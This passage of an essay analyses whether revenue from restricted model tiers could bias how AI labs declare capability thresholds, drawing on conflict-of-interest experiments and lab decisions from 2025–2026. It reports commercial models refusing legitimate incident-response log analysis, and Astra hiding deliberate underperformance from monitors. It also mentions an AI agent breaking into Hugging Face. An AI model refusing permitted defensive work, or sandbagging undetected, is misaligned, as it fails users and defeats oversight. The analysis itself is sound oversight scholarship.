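The essay cites two published estimates of the elasticity, one between 0.2 and 0.5 and the other between 0.4 and 0.7, so reasonable people could reach either verdict. Anthropic also argued that doubling the pace would take roughly ten times the productivity gain it had observed, which implies an elasticity of about 0.19, just below the lower range. The essay's criticism of that argument is fair, but it doesn't show that Anthropic was motivated by money. Anthropic had already restricted Mythos Preview for other reasons, so the tier's income did not depend on the verdict.

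Outsiders can struggle with such evidence too. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations. Both METR's evaluators and Anthropic's researchers were unsure how to weigh it. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could speed up other developers. Readers therefore have to take much of the reasoning on trust.

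A lab can also change a threshold's wording. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) says that AI companies have set their thresholds "in an ad hoc manner, with limited justification". If a company never fully explained its original threshold, outsiders have little basis for judging a revision. Anthropic revised its threshold for novel biological weapons on 26 May 2026, two weeks before it released Mythos 5 and judged that the model did not meet the new version. Anthropic said the revision tracked the danger more closely. That may well be right, but the timing raises the same doubt as OpenAI's rewrite of its framework after Astra came close to Critical.

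A lab can also benefit, less obviously, from choosing when to make a true declaration. In early November 2026, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" its research threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, read METR's findings as showing that it already had. On 9 November, Anthropic judged that its newest model, Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold. The next day it made its forecast-based declaration that the company had. Zinner points out that both can be true, since the first judgement concerned a single model and the second the direction of the company's research. No tier depended on this threshold, and the dispute was over days. If a tier were at stake, the same freedom over timing would let a lab announce a welcome crossing at a product launch, or delay announcing an unwelcome one until customers had renewed their contracts.

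The slowest effect comes from the staff and contracts that a lab adds to run a tier. The lab hires people to check customers, sell access and support partners, and their jobs depend on the restriction continuing. They may also know the most about how attackers use such models, so executives will ask for their opinion. As more contracts and careers come to depend on the tier, T rises well above the tier's yearly sales. At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer, who also reviews major contracts, makes the final determination when a new model requires an update between risk reports. Even if the officer has no personal interest in any tier, many colleagues who do will share their views with the officer.

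### Is it good if caution pays?

There is a good case for letting labs profit from safety restrictions. If every restriction loses money, a lab always has a reason to play down danger. Income from a restricted tier weakens that reason, and it may persuade investors to tolerate safeguards they would otherwise resist.

The case is stronger because a lab doesn't bear all the harm it might cause. Gan's model includes this effect, and *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) describes a private lab as maximising its profit minus only its own share of the harm. Suppose open sale of a dangerous model would cost society 500, five times what it costs the lab, and restricting the model would cost society 25 in lost useful work. An impartial assessor would restrict it when p is above 25/500, or 0.05. The lab in the first illustration waits until 0.20. If a tier cuts the lab's net cost of restricting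 from 20 to 5, the lab's cut-off also falls to 0.05, so the profit has corrected its bias. If the tier earns more than that, the lab will restrict some models that the assessor would release.

So profitable caution helps only up to a point, and nobody can locate that point in practice. It also helps only when customers will pay for the dangerous capability. Banks will pay for a model that finds software flaws, and drug companies for one that designs proteins, but there is no comparable market for a lab's decision to slow down its own automated research. A lab that relied on profit to keep it careful would be most careful about cybersecurity and biology, and less so about losing control of its own systems. Once the lab earns money from a restricted tier, it also has a reason not to declare that a model has crossed the next threshold if doing so would threaten that income.

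Ben Thompson, who writes Stratechery, accepts that Anthropic's safety arguments are sincere but compares the company to Apple, which presents self-serving choices as good for its users and is often right. He respects this mix of conviction and self-interest because it works. He also fears it, because people who are sure of their good intentions can talk themselves into bad actions, and the stakes are far higher in AI than in phones.

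Thompson worries that the money could distort the company's estimate. If the safe choice keeps being the profitable one, nobody at the company has to choose between safety and profit, so nobody finds out which one is driving the decision. Experiments can test whether a financial stake changes the judgments of people who mean to be honest.

The AI critic Gary Marcus is more cynical. In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, he describes a routine of "scare, hype, release" that goes back to OpenAI's 2019 warnings about GPT-2, a language model that some of Anthropic's future founders worked on. He points out that Anthropic called Mythos too dangerous to release and had a version on general sale two months later.

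The timing fits Marcus's account, but it also fits a company that spent two months building safeguards. The Irish broadcaster RTÉ agreed that talk of danger could be good publicity, but found that the caution had substance, since some Glasswing partners reported that Mythos was better at finding flaws than earlier tools. Anthropic's share prospectus also fits Marcus's account less well. Mowshowitz thinks the company used it to play down both the danger and its own willingness to pay for safety. A company that exaggerated danger to raise its valuation would have had strong reason to play up both in the prospectus, unless it thought that investors and customers wanted to hear different things.

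### Which mistake does more harm?

Over-declaration mostly hurts people who would have used the model well. After an AI agent broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, the company's response team tried to use leading commercial models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. Commey recounts that the models refused because the requests contained real attack commands, so the team finished the job with an open model on its own machines. Ordinary safeguards caused these refusals, but a mistaken declaration would cause more.

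Restricting a model can even favour attackers. Commey's model compares how quickly well-resourced attackers and ordinary defenders find a substitute for a restricted model, whether by theft, distillation or a rival's release. In the baseline, attackers take 1.05 years on average and defenders 1.43, so defenders go without for four or five months longer. Commey chose these figures for illustration, and stresses that releasing the model may still be worse, because casual attackers often have no substitute. Customers and governments may also stop believing a lab that keeps announcing dangers that never appear.

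If a lab under-declares a dangerous model's capabilities, the model gets weaker safeguards than it needs. A lab that hosts its own model can withdraw it later, but it can't recall a stolen copy or undo an attack. Anthropic conceded in June that a determined, well-resourced state could have a significant chance of gaining access to the unguarded biological abilities of Mythos 5, for instance by stealing the model. Under-declaring a model with such abilities could lead to many deaths, whereas a lab can reverse an over-declaration by opening up access.

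Under-declaration is also harder to notice than over-declaration. Customers shut out of a model complain, and rivals offer them an alternative. But when a lab wrongly decides a model is below a threshold, there may be no announcement to dispute and no required outside review. Under-declaration is therefore the more serious error, even if tiers make over-declaration more common.

### How could an outsider detect bias?

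No single decision can prove bias, because an honest lab will sometimes make a mistake that happens to be profitable. A run of decisions is more informative. If money is influencing the verdicts, outsiders should see at least some of these patterns:

1. The lab's standard of proof changes with the cost. It declares a threshold crossed because it "cannot rule out" the ability when a declaration helps a tier, but asks for firm evidence when a declaration would delay a release. An honest lab applies one standard, or explains in advance why thresholds differ.

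2. Outside experts who see the same evidence disagree with the lab mostly in one direction, and it is the direction that would cost the lab money. Honest errors should fall on both sides. A single disagreement, such as METR's with Anthropic over the July models, is not a pattern.

3. The lab rewrites its thresholds shortly before it has to apply them to an important model, and the changes usually make the profitable verdict easier to reach. Honest revisions should sometimes make it harder, and should also come when no decision is pending.

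4. The lab declares dangers that it can sell access to, but is slow to declare those that bring only costs, such as automated research. An honest lab sometimes makes an expensive declaration that no customer will pay for.

5. Restrictions outlast the danger that justified them. Commey cites a July 2026 finding by the UK's AI Security Institute that the best open models perform about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Once anyone can download a similar ability, an honest lab should loosen its tier or explain what risk remains, while a biased one keeps charging for access.

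## Does a financial stake change the verdicts of people who mean to be honest?

In most of the experiments, people with good reasons to be accurate still leaned towards the side they had been given, although the lean was often modest and some attempts to reproduce it failed. Being on a side seems to matter more than how much it pays, so a remedy that deals only with pay may leave much of the bias in place.

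### One case file, two readings

Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues (1995), in *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining*, gave pairs of people the same 27 pages of testimony from a Texas lawsuit in which a motorcyclist sued a driver for $100,000. One person played the plaintiff and the other the defendant. Each guessed what a real judge had awarded from the same testimony, and could earn a small bonus for guessing within $5,000. The pair then had half an hour to settle, with legal fees rising every five minutes.

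Pairs who learned their roles before reading the file settled less often than pairs who learned them only after reading it and making their guesses. Autor (2006) points out in the lecture notes *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* that once the analysis allows for differences in how the two sides saw the case, the timing no longer seems to matter. So knowing the roles first apparently reduced settlements by changing how people read the file.

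*Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) used the same case with 49 pairs of business students, who all knew their roles from the start. Among the 26 pairs who got no special instructions, plaintiffs expected the judge to award $21,783 more than defendants did. The actual award was $30,560. Nine of the 26 pairs never settled.

That gap may be overstated. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the 1995 experiment on computers and found a much smaller effect in the same direction. Their Bayesian analysis of the old and new data combined put most of the weight on there being no effect. They still call the replication a success, which is generous, though they did find that people who knew their role weighed the legal arguments in their own favour. Outside the laboratory, Babcock and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining Bargaining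 Impasse*, describe a similar bias in negotiations between teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania, but the negotiators may have been posturing.

### Experts and the side that hires them

Like students, professionals can be biased by their role. In *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010), 139 auditors from one of the four largest US accounting firms judged five short cases in which the accounting rules had no clear answer. Half read that the company under review had hired them as its auditor, and half that they worked for an outsider thinking of investing in it. The first group approved the company's accounts 29% of the time and the second 21%, a gap of just over a third of a standard deviation. The auditors' own valuations leaned the same way, but the difference was not statistically significant.

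The effect is small, but the prompt was also weak. The clients were hypothetical, and nobody had to justify an answer to a client. The auditors also had unusual reasons to be careful. They had all recently come from Arthur Andersen, which shut down after a conviction for obstructing justice, and they had just signed a consent form headed "Auditor independence and bias".

Forensic psychologists and psychiatrists shifted their judgments further toward the side they thought had hired them. For *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013) paid 108 of these experts to score the same offenders' files, leading some to believe they worked for the defence and others for the prosecution. According to Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court*, each expert spent 15 minutes with a lawyer who claimed to represent one side, then scored three or four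 files for $100 each. The fee did not depend on the scores they gave.

On a checklist for psychopathy, the prosecution's experts scored the same offenders about three points higher than the defence's experts did, and differences across the study ranged up to 0.85 standard deviations. When two experts use this checklist for research, their scores are within two points of each other 92% of the time. Across every possible pairing of a prosecution expert with a defence expert, the prosecution expert's score was more than six points higher in 29% of pairs, while ordinary error would produce a gap that large in under 3%.

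Offenders who score 30 or more on the checklist are usually considered dangerous. If the two sides' experts are equally biased in opposite directions, an offender who deserves a 29 gets 27.5 from the defence's expert and 30.5 from the prosecution's. A bias of that size can change the outcome of close cases but not clear ones.

In real trials, lawyers may pick experts who already agree with them. *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?* points out that most of the evidence comes from field studies, which can't separate the effect of this selection from the effect of being hired. Murrie's team assigned each expert to a side, so selection by lawyers can't explain their result.

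Later experiments have had mixed results. Otzipka and Volbert (2026), in *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, asked 159 German psychologists and psychology students to judge an allegation of child abuse on behalf of the defence, the victim's lawyer or the court. On a scale of 0 to 100, the defence's experts rated the allegation's credibility at about 20 and the victim's experts at about 27, but the differences between the groups just missed statistical significance. The groups also differed slightly in which evidence they picked as most important, and this difference was barely significant. Otzipka and Volbert report that one earlier team produced this kind of bias with letters from opposing lawyers, but another team used the same letters and did not produce it.

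### Does more money mean more bias?

Moore and colleagues varied the pay in a second experiment, with 112 people in groups of four: a buyer, a seller and an agent for each. All four read the same material about a company for sale. After advising their clients, the agents gave the researchers a private valuation. They earned an extra $3 if it fell within $3 million of a panel of professors' valuation, which was $14 million. Sellers' agents averaged $17.6 million and buyers' agents $9.8 million, a gap of more than one standard deviation.

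Some agents earned a flat $9, some earned a payment that depended on the sale price, and some hoped their client would reward them with future business. The type of pay made no significant difference to their private valuations. Agents on the flat fee gained nothing by favouring their client, and lost money if doing so cost them the accuracy bonus, but they favoured the client anyway. The bias affected their own estimates as well as what they told their clients.

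The experiment had only 56 agents in six groups, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect of pay. The sums were also tiny, since an agent whose pay followed the price earned $2.50 for moving it by $5 million. The result doesn't show that shares in an AI company are harmless, but it suggests that taking shares away from a lab's safety staff might not be enough to prevent bias if they still work for the lab.

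The agents knew that their role had affected them, but not by how much. Buyers' agents thought it had lowered their valuations by $0.13 million on average, but their valuations were $4.2 million below the professors'. In a third experiment, with another 112 people, 57% of agents bet that they were within $1.5 million of the professors' figure, but only 25% were.

Experts are no better at spotting bias in themselves. Murrie's team sent participants their scores and found that they mostly thought other kinds of expert were vulnerable. Public employees suspected private practitioners, and older experts suspected younger ones. *Improving Criminal Responsibility Determinations Using Structured Professional Judgment* reports that forensic evaluators trust willpower and introspection, which are poor protection against a bias people can't see.

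The experiments may understate what happens over a career, because a single laboratory session can't test the effect of working for the same company for years. *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) uses the term "moral seduction" to explain why professionals are often unaware of how far conflicts of interest have compromised them.

### Does it help to disclose the conflict?

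Cain, Loewenstein and Moore tested this in 2005 with 147 students and six jars of coins, worth $18.16 on average. Advisers examined each jar closely and wrote a suggested value for an estimator, who saw the jar for about ten seconds. In every group, estimators earned more for being accurate. Some advisers also earned more when the estimator was accurate, while others earned more when the estimator guessed too high. In one of the two groups with this conflict of interest, estimators received a note disclosing it. The averages below come from Cain's dissertation, *The Dirt on Coming Clean*.

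| | Adviser paid for accuracy | Conflict, not disclosed | Conflict, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |

Disclosure raised the advisers' suggestions by $4. Estimators discounted the advice more, but only by about $2.50, so their estimates were less accurate than without disclosure. The advisers' private estimates didn't differ significantly, so most of the exaggeration was probably deliberate. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011) suggest in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* that advisers may exaggerate because they expect a warned listener to discount what they hear, and that they may also feel the warning gives them permission.

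The jars were hard to value, and people generally guessed too low, so a second experiment used houses that had sold for about $190,000 on average. It had 261 participants and kept each adviser with the same estimator for four rounds. Advisers with a hidden conflict suggested $236,137 on average, and those with a disclosed conflict suggested $255,394. A later replication also found that disclosure made the advice more biased, but that it had little effect on the estimators' guesses.

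Other experiments have found that disclosure helps. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, argue that many of these experiments make it unrealistically obvious that the adviser is lying. That criticism applies well to threshold decisions, where a biased assessor may be sincere. If Anthropic or OpenAI published the revenue of its restricted tiers, readers would learn how large the stake was, but not how far to discount the lab's verdict. Disclosure should be more useful to an evaluator who can examine the evidence than to a student who has ten seconds to look at a jar and estimate its contents.

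### What reduces the bias?

Warning people about the bias doesn't seem to remove it. In earlier research, Babcock and colleagues found that people who had been warned expected the bias in their opponent but not in themselves. A bonus for accuracy didn't remove it either.

Making people list the weaknesses in their own case worked much better. In the 1997 experiment, 23 pairs did this before negotiating. The gap between their predictions fell to $4,676, and only one pair failed to settle. But the instructions also told them that judges' rulings often disappoint both sides, so some students may have lowered their expectations because of that statement rather than the exercise.

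Similar techniques have done less for people playing expert witnesses. Otzipka and Volbert describe experiments in which asking participants to consider information on both sides made no difference. In their own study, they tested a stricter method by having participants fill in a grid showing whether each piece of evidence fitted each possible explanation. The grid had no significant effect on participants' ratings or on the evidence they chose. Requiring a lab's staff to write down the case against their own conclusion would be a sensible precaution, but the lab shouldn't rely on it.

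There is better evidence, at least in bargaining, that forming a judgement before learning one's side reduces bias. Lab employees can't forget who employs them, but testers could grade a model's answers without knowing which model produced them or what score would trigger a restriction. Forming an independent judgement first may help less once people know their side. Moore and colleagues asked half of the auditors in their study to work out the right accounting before judging the company's version, and it made no difference.

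Stricter scoring rules may help too. Murrie's experts were less biased when they used a second risk scale, which required less judgement than the psychopathy checklist. That counts in favour of OpenAI's practice of setting test scores in advance.

A firm default might also limit the bias. German experts must rule out every alternative explanation before they call a statement credible, and Otzipka and Volbert suggest that this may be why all the groups in their study gave low ratings. OpenAI has a similar default of treating doubtful cases as threshold crossings. Staff can still disagree about which cases are doubtful, and the default probably makes OpenAI more likely to declare a threshold crossed when it hasn't been.

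### How much of this applies to a threshold decision?

The conditions that produced bias in these experiments are common in AI labs. Otzipka and Volbert cite earlier work in which experts favoured the side that hired them, but mainly when the evidence was ambiguous. Anthropic's evidence on whether Mythos Preview had doubled the pace of AI progress was at least as ambiguous as the evidence in a disputed road accident. The people who judge such evidence are experts, but the experiments with auditors and forensic psychologists suggest that expertise gives little protection against bias.

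A lab is in a worse position than a court to notice this bias. A court hears from both sides, and the researchers could measure the bias because the two sides' answers differed. At a lab, the people who write, review and approve an assessment all work for the same company, and many may own shares in it. If they all lean the same way, they will agree with each other and the bias won't show.

Other differences could weaken the bias at AI labs. The participants mostly worked alone, for about an hour, on problems that had no consequences for them afterwards. A threshold decision takes longer, involves several people and leaves a written record that could embarrass the company later. None of these experiments tested a committee working under such a procedure. Colleagues may catch weak arguments that one person would miss, but they are less likely to notice a bias they share.

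A lab's interest is also harder to identify than a plaintiff's. A plaintiff always wants a larger award, but a lab can gain or lose from declaring that a model has crossed a threshold. Safety staff may take pride in finding dangers, and sales staff in meeting a launch date. A financial stake is unlikely to bias the verdict much when nobody knows which verdict would be more profitable. The risk is greatest when the evidence is close and everyone involved knows which verdict would let the launch go ahead.

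## What do the labs' threshold decisions of 2025 and 2026 show?

Labs have mostly declared a threshold crossed when they could still put the model on general sale at once or within weeks. They declared biology thresholds crossed before either lab sold a restricted model to biologists, so income from such sales is unlikely to have been the reason. The best evidence of bias comes from Anthropic's research threshold, which involves no such sales, and it suggests a bias towards understating the danger.

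The table lists the main threshold decisions. Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer make these decisions at Anthropic, while OpenAI's leadership makes them at OpenAI, with advice from its Safety Advisory Group. The fourth column shows whether the lab was selling a restricted tier for the capability in question.

| Date | Decision | Evidence the lab cited | Tier on sale? | What followed |
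|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May 2025 | Anthropic treats Claude Opus 4 as over its lower biological and chemical weapons threshold | Could not rule the ability out | No | General release the same day |
| 17 July 2025 | OpenAI treats ChatGPT agent as High in biology | Precaution, without direct proof | No | Release to subscribers the same day |
| 5 February 2026 | OpenAI treats GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity | Precaution, without direct proof | Yes, from that day | Release the same day |
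| 10 February 2026 | Anthropic finds Claude Opus 4.6 below its research threshold | Mainly a staff survey | No | Model already on sale |
| April 2026 | Anthropic finds Mythos Preview below its research threshold | Estimates on both sides of a doubling | No | No effect on access |
| April 2026 | Anthropic restricts Mythos Preview, with no threshold decision on cyberattacks | Skill at finding and exploiting software flaws | Yes, from that day | Public version in June |
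| June 2026 | Anthropic finds Mythos 5 below its threshold for novel biological weapons | A "much less clear" judgement than before | Yes, announced at launch | Public version released too |
| 14 August 2026 | Anthropic finds its models up to 15 July below its research threshold | Speed-up estimated at less than 2 | No | Development continues |
| 1 September 2026 | OpenAI rates Astra Critical in cybersecurity | Working attacks on hardened software | Yes | General release on 3 September |
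| 9 November 2026 | Anthropic finds Mythos 5.2 below its research threshold | An "uncertain" assessment | No | Model on sale |
| 10 November 2026 | Anthropic finds its research threshold met | Forecasts and the overall pace of progress | No | More monitoring and reporting |

### Biology came first

Claude Opus 4 went on sale in May 2025 under stronger safeguards than any earlier Claude model. Anthropic could no longer rule out that the model could help someone with basic technical training make a biological or chemical weapon, though it had not concluded that the model had this ability. As a precaution, it activated ASL-3, one of the numbered protection levels in its policy at the time. ASL-3 combined filters on conversations about such weapons with tighter security against theft of the model.

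Eight days earlier, Anthropic had narrowed the security half of that standard. According to its log of policy changes, it amended a footnote to exclude sophisticated insiders from the attackers ASL-3 security must withstand. The old text had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic called the revision minor, but it made the declaration easier to act on, and outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic would have made the same decision without the change.

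Anthropic was less cautious about the same model's ability to work on its own. It ruled that Opus 4 did not reach the next level's autonomy threshold. METR saw the internal evidence for that ruling when it reviewed a pilot report on sabotage risk.

OpenAI's first biology decision was much the same. In July 2025 it released ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and carry out tasks. OpenAI treated the system as High in biology without definite evidence that it could help a novice cause severe harm.

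Neither lab had a restricted model to sell to biologists at that point. Neither had to give up a launch, because both already had the filters that the declaration required. The two cases show that labs will declare a danger without a restricted tier to profit from, but not that they will do so when they have much to lose.

A declaration also protects people only if the lab applies the safeguards. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an eleven-month gap that Anthropic disclosed in its August 2026 risk report. In the same report, Anthropic downgraded a safety verdict it had given itself in February.

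### The first High rating for cybersecurity

OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026, when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for programmers. It again applied the rating as a precaution, without conclusive evidence that the model could automate an attack from start to finish. The same day, it opened Trusted Access for Cyber, a forerunner of Daybreak that gave users who verified their identity fewer refusals on security work.

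OpenAI had announced in December that it expected High ratings and was planning a programme of this kind, so the plan came before the rating that justified it. A company looking for an excuse to sell privileged access would do this, but so would one that expected the ability and prepared for it. The second explanation fits February's terms better, because members paid ordinary prices and OpenAI gave away $10 million in credits.

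### Why did Anthropic hold back Mythos Preview?

Anthropic's safety policy did not require it to restrict Mythos Preview. The policy has no threshold for cyberattacks, and Anthropic's log doesn't record one being added or removed that spring. On 2 April 2026 the company clarified that it may take measures such as pausing development even when the policy doesn't require them. It announced Project Glasswing five days later. Anthropic therefore opened its best-known restricted tier without declaring that any threshold had been crossed, and a lab that can do this doesn't need to over-declare thresholds to restrict access.

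People still disagree about why it did so. Anthropic says the model was too good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and independent tests support that explanation. The UK's AI Security Institute had Mythos Preview attempt a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the exercise, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. Nobody was defending the simulated network, so the test doesn't show how the model would do against a well-guarded target.

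A few weeks later the institute got a similar result from GPT-5.5, which OpenAI was selling to the general public. The ability could still do harm, but the sale shows that OpenAI thought filters and identity checks were enough. Anthropic therefore had a real choice about how to respond to the danger.

A shortage of computing power would also explain a small customer list and a price five times that of Opus, and it could explain part of the two-month wait. Anthropic was short of capacity in June, when it rationed Fable 5. But a shortage doesn't explain why Anthropic chose organisations responsible for critical software, or why the public version still blocks hacking requests from customers who pay the same price per token as the vetted ones.

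It is harder to judge whether Anthropic restricted access to protect against copying. Limiting access to a few dozen known customers would have made it hard for a rival to collect the model's answers, and Anthropic was worried enough about copying to build filters against it into Fable 5. But if copying had been the main reason for the restriction, Anthropic would have had to believe by June that the new filters solved most of the problem. No public evidence rules that out.

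Another explanation, Gary Marcus's, is that Anthropic wanted publicity, and it did get a great deal. But that motive fits almost anything the company could have done next, since an early release would show that the danger was hype and a late one would prolong the mystery. Anthropic also paid for the publicity with lost sales and up to $100 million in credits.

The model's danger explains more of the details than the other motives do, particularly the choice of partners and the filters that stayed in place after June. The other motives are compatible with it and probably made the decision easier. An executive who believed the model was dangerous and knew the chips were scarce would not have had to decide which reason mattered more.

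### From Critical to general sale in two days

OpenAI's first decision at the Critical threshold was about Astra. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it had concluded the previous night, after a few days of internal tests, that it could not rule out Critical abilities in the model. It had rated none of its earlier models above High in cybersecurity.

By 1 September OpenAI had stronger evidence. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can build attacks from known flaws. OpenAI worried that the model had seen the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 serious, recently disclosed flaws in V8, the engine that runs web code in Chrome. According to OpenAI, Astra took control of the software far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, wrote much less text, and used two previously unknown flaws. In sessions led by experts, it also built an attack that escaped a hardened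 browser's protections when the browser opened a file, and another that gave an ordinary user full control of a hardened operating system.

A model can meet the threshold by mounting such attacks on "many" critical systems without human help, but OpenAI's published examples come from a few pieces of software, and experts led some of the work. OpenAI declared the threshold met despite that gap. If the declaration overstated the model's abilities, it did so only mildly, because the model had written working attacks that used previously unknown flaws. Neither of OpenAI's two September announcements reports an outside body's assessment of the rating.

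The decision slowed OpenAI's development. OpenAI had already paused some training for two weeks after one of its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, and it held back certain larger training runs for longer. It restarted the main one on 28 August, four days before the rating. X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026) reported in mid-August that the company was slowing development and delaying a model release for a safety review. But the breach would have forced much of this anyway, so it isn't clear how much of the delay was due to the threshold.

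OpenAI made Astra generally available only two days after the rating. It judged its safeguards sufficient, since Astra refused 91.5% of a set of attempts to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for Sol. OpenAI also added monitoring of the model's reasoning and actions, which it said took significant computing power. In the same overview, it conceded that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol. When testers told Astra to perform below its ability, it did so undetected.

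The Critical rating made Daybreak membership more valuable without preventing the public launch, which gives a lab a financial reason to rate a model's capabilities too high. But OpenAI paused internal work in August before it knew what the safeguards would cost or when it could launch. A company would be less likely to do that if it wanted the rating mainly to sell a membership tier.

### The research threshold and a speed-up of 1.97

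The closest decisions have involved Anthropic's research threshold. In February 2026, the company judged that Opus 4.6 was below the threshold, relying mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR reviewed the corresponding section of Anthropic's February risk report and concluded that it did not adequately support its claim of very low risk. The sample was small, the questions were coarse, and earlier METR research had found that people answer such surveys unreliably. METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the danger that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

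METR would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. It accepted the conclusion because its own tests supported it and nobody had publicly reported the model automating a major field. The conclusion was therefore probably right, even though the argument for it was poor. In a separate review of the sabotage report on the same model, METR (2026) found the evidence generally clear.

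Anthropic gained little from deciding that the model had not crossed the threshold. If it had crossed, Anthropic would have had to write a case explaining the risks of the model pursuing its own goals and how the company had reduced them. Anthropic published a sabotage report on those risks anyway.

Anthropic then changed the threshold. The version that applied to Opus 4.6 concerned the full automation of entry-level research. Anthropic rewrote its policy two weeks later, and the current text has no such threshold. On 2 April it specified that doubling researchers' productivity would not count as doubling the pace of progress. Five days later it announced Mythos Preview. Staff who used the model estimated that it made them four times as productive. If doubling productivity had counted, that estimate would have put the model well over the threshold.

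Anthropic said that readers had found the old wording ambiguous and that the change didn't significantly alter the policy. That is plausible, since "two years of AI progress" more naturally describes progress than productivity. But when it changed the wording, Anthropic presumably already had some idea of how much Mythos Preview helped its researchers.

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report covered models up to 15 July. In the public version, the company wrote that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". According to SiliconANGLE, it added that it was less confident of this than before. Anthropic expressed more doubt in the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company's central estimate there was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also wrote that it seemed "plausible we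 do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, just below the threshold of 2. In the example Anthropic uses to explain its policy, AI improves ninefold in a normal year and 81-fold in a year at the threshold. At a speed-up of 1.97, it would improve about 76-fold (9 to the power of 1.97). METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

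This probably doesn't count as under-declaration. Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic, who had seen the private evidence, leaned towards the view that the models had not crossed the threshold by mid-July. But Anthropic did not say publicly how close the call was, which made its position look safer than its own staff thought it was.

The cause of the speed-up mattered as well as its size. Anthropic was fairly confident that something other than AI had caused the acceleration of 2025, though it believed AI had become a key factor in sustaining the faster trend. Under the policy, the baseline includes the fastest sustained pace reached without much help from AI, so attributing a lasting speed-up to other causes raises the baseline for judging the next one. Outsiders can't easily check that attribution, and Anthropic's own staff didn't agree on it.

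The report was candid in other respects. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) says that Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low" and revealed an unreleased model that appeared stronger than its best Mythos model. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, found many alarming disclosures that Anthropic didn't have to make, and took them as a moderately good sign, assuming the company wasn't leaving out the worst. Anthropic also published the filter failure two months before filing a prospectus, which it would hardly have done if it shaded every judgement to suit its investors.

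### What METR saw, and on what terms

METR's access and freedom to publish both grew over the autumn. METR (2026) assessed the research abilities of Mythos 5.1 for the model's September release under an unpaid agreement. It relied mainly on what Anthropic supplied, including scores on 212 benchmarks and an interview with one employee. It had ten business days to run a few tests of its own. Anthropic could edit METR's draft, and METR then signed off on the final text.

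Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* on the internal report alone. Anthropic had the right to veto the review, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. In its two November publications, METR could at least tell readers when a redaction affected its findings.

The larger of those is METR's assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Between 12 August and 29 October, Anthropic gave METR internal training data, scores for unreleased models and time with its researchers. METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models themselves. Most of its team concluded that by October Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised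 if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier pace.

The published part of the case depends on a composite of many benchmark scores, which rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. Other reasonable assumptions about task difficulty give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that the ratio falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other labs' models. The 1.9 figure also depends on data that only Anthropic could provide. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that adding unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

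These results allow a rough check on Anthropic's April argument that doubling the pace of progress would take about a fortyfold productivity gain, roughly ten times what it had observed. In informal emoji polls in October, staff put their gain at about 12 times, which by the April reasoning would speed up progress about 1.6 times. METR credits AI with roughly 80% of the acceleration it found, which works out to a speedup of about 1.7 times from AI alone. The two figures are close, so the April argument is better supported than it appeared at the time, although emoji polls are weak evidence and METR gave them little weight.

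Cotra, who works at METR but did not see the confidential version, estimated that a gain of only about 10 times would double the pace. She concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

Sam McCandlish, the co-founder who serves as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, agreed with many of METR's conclusions. According to Brinsa, he defended the redactions by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other labs go faster. Both reasons may be sound, but McCandlish is one of the two people who decide whether the threshold has been crossed, and he gave a commercial reason for withholding the evidence.

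### A declaration during a share sale

Anthropic changed its account of the research threshold twice in fifteen days by amending its share prospectus. On 26 October 2026, it warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards, and said it had not designated any current model as over the threshold. On 2 November, it admitted that it had missed such an acceleration in the past, and said it might soon meet the threshold. On 10 November, it removed the statement about current models and declared the threshold met, based on what it expected from future models.

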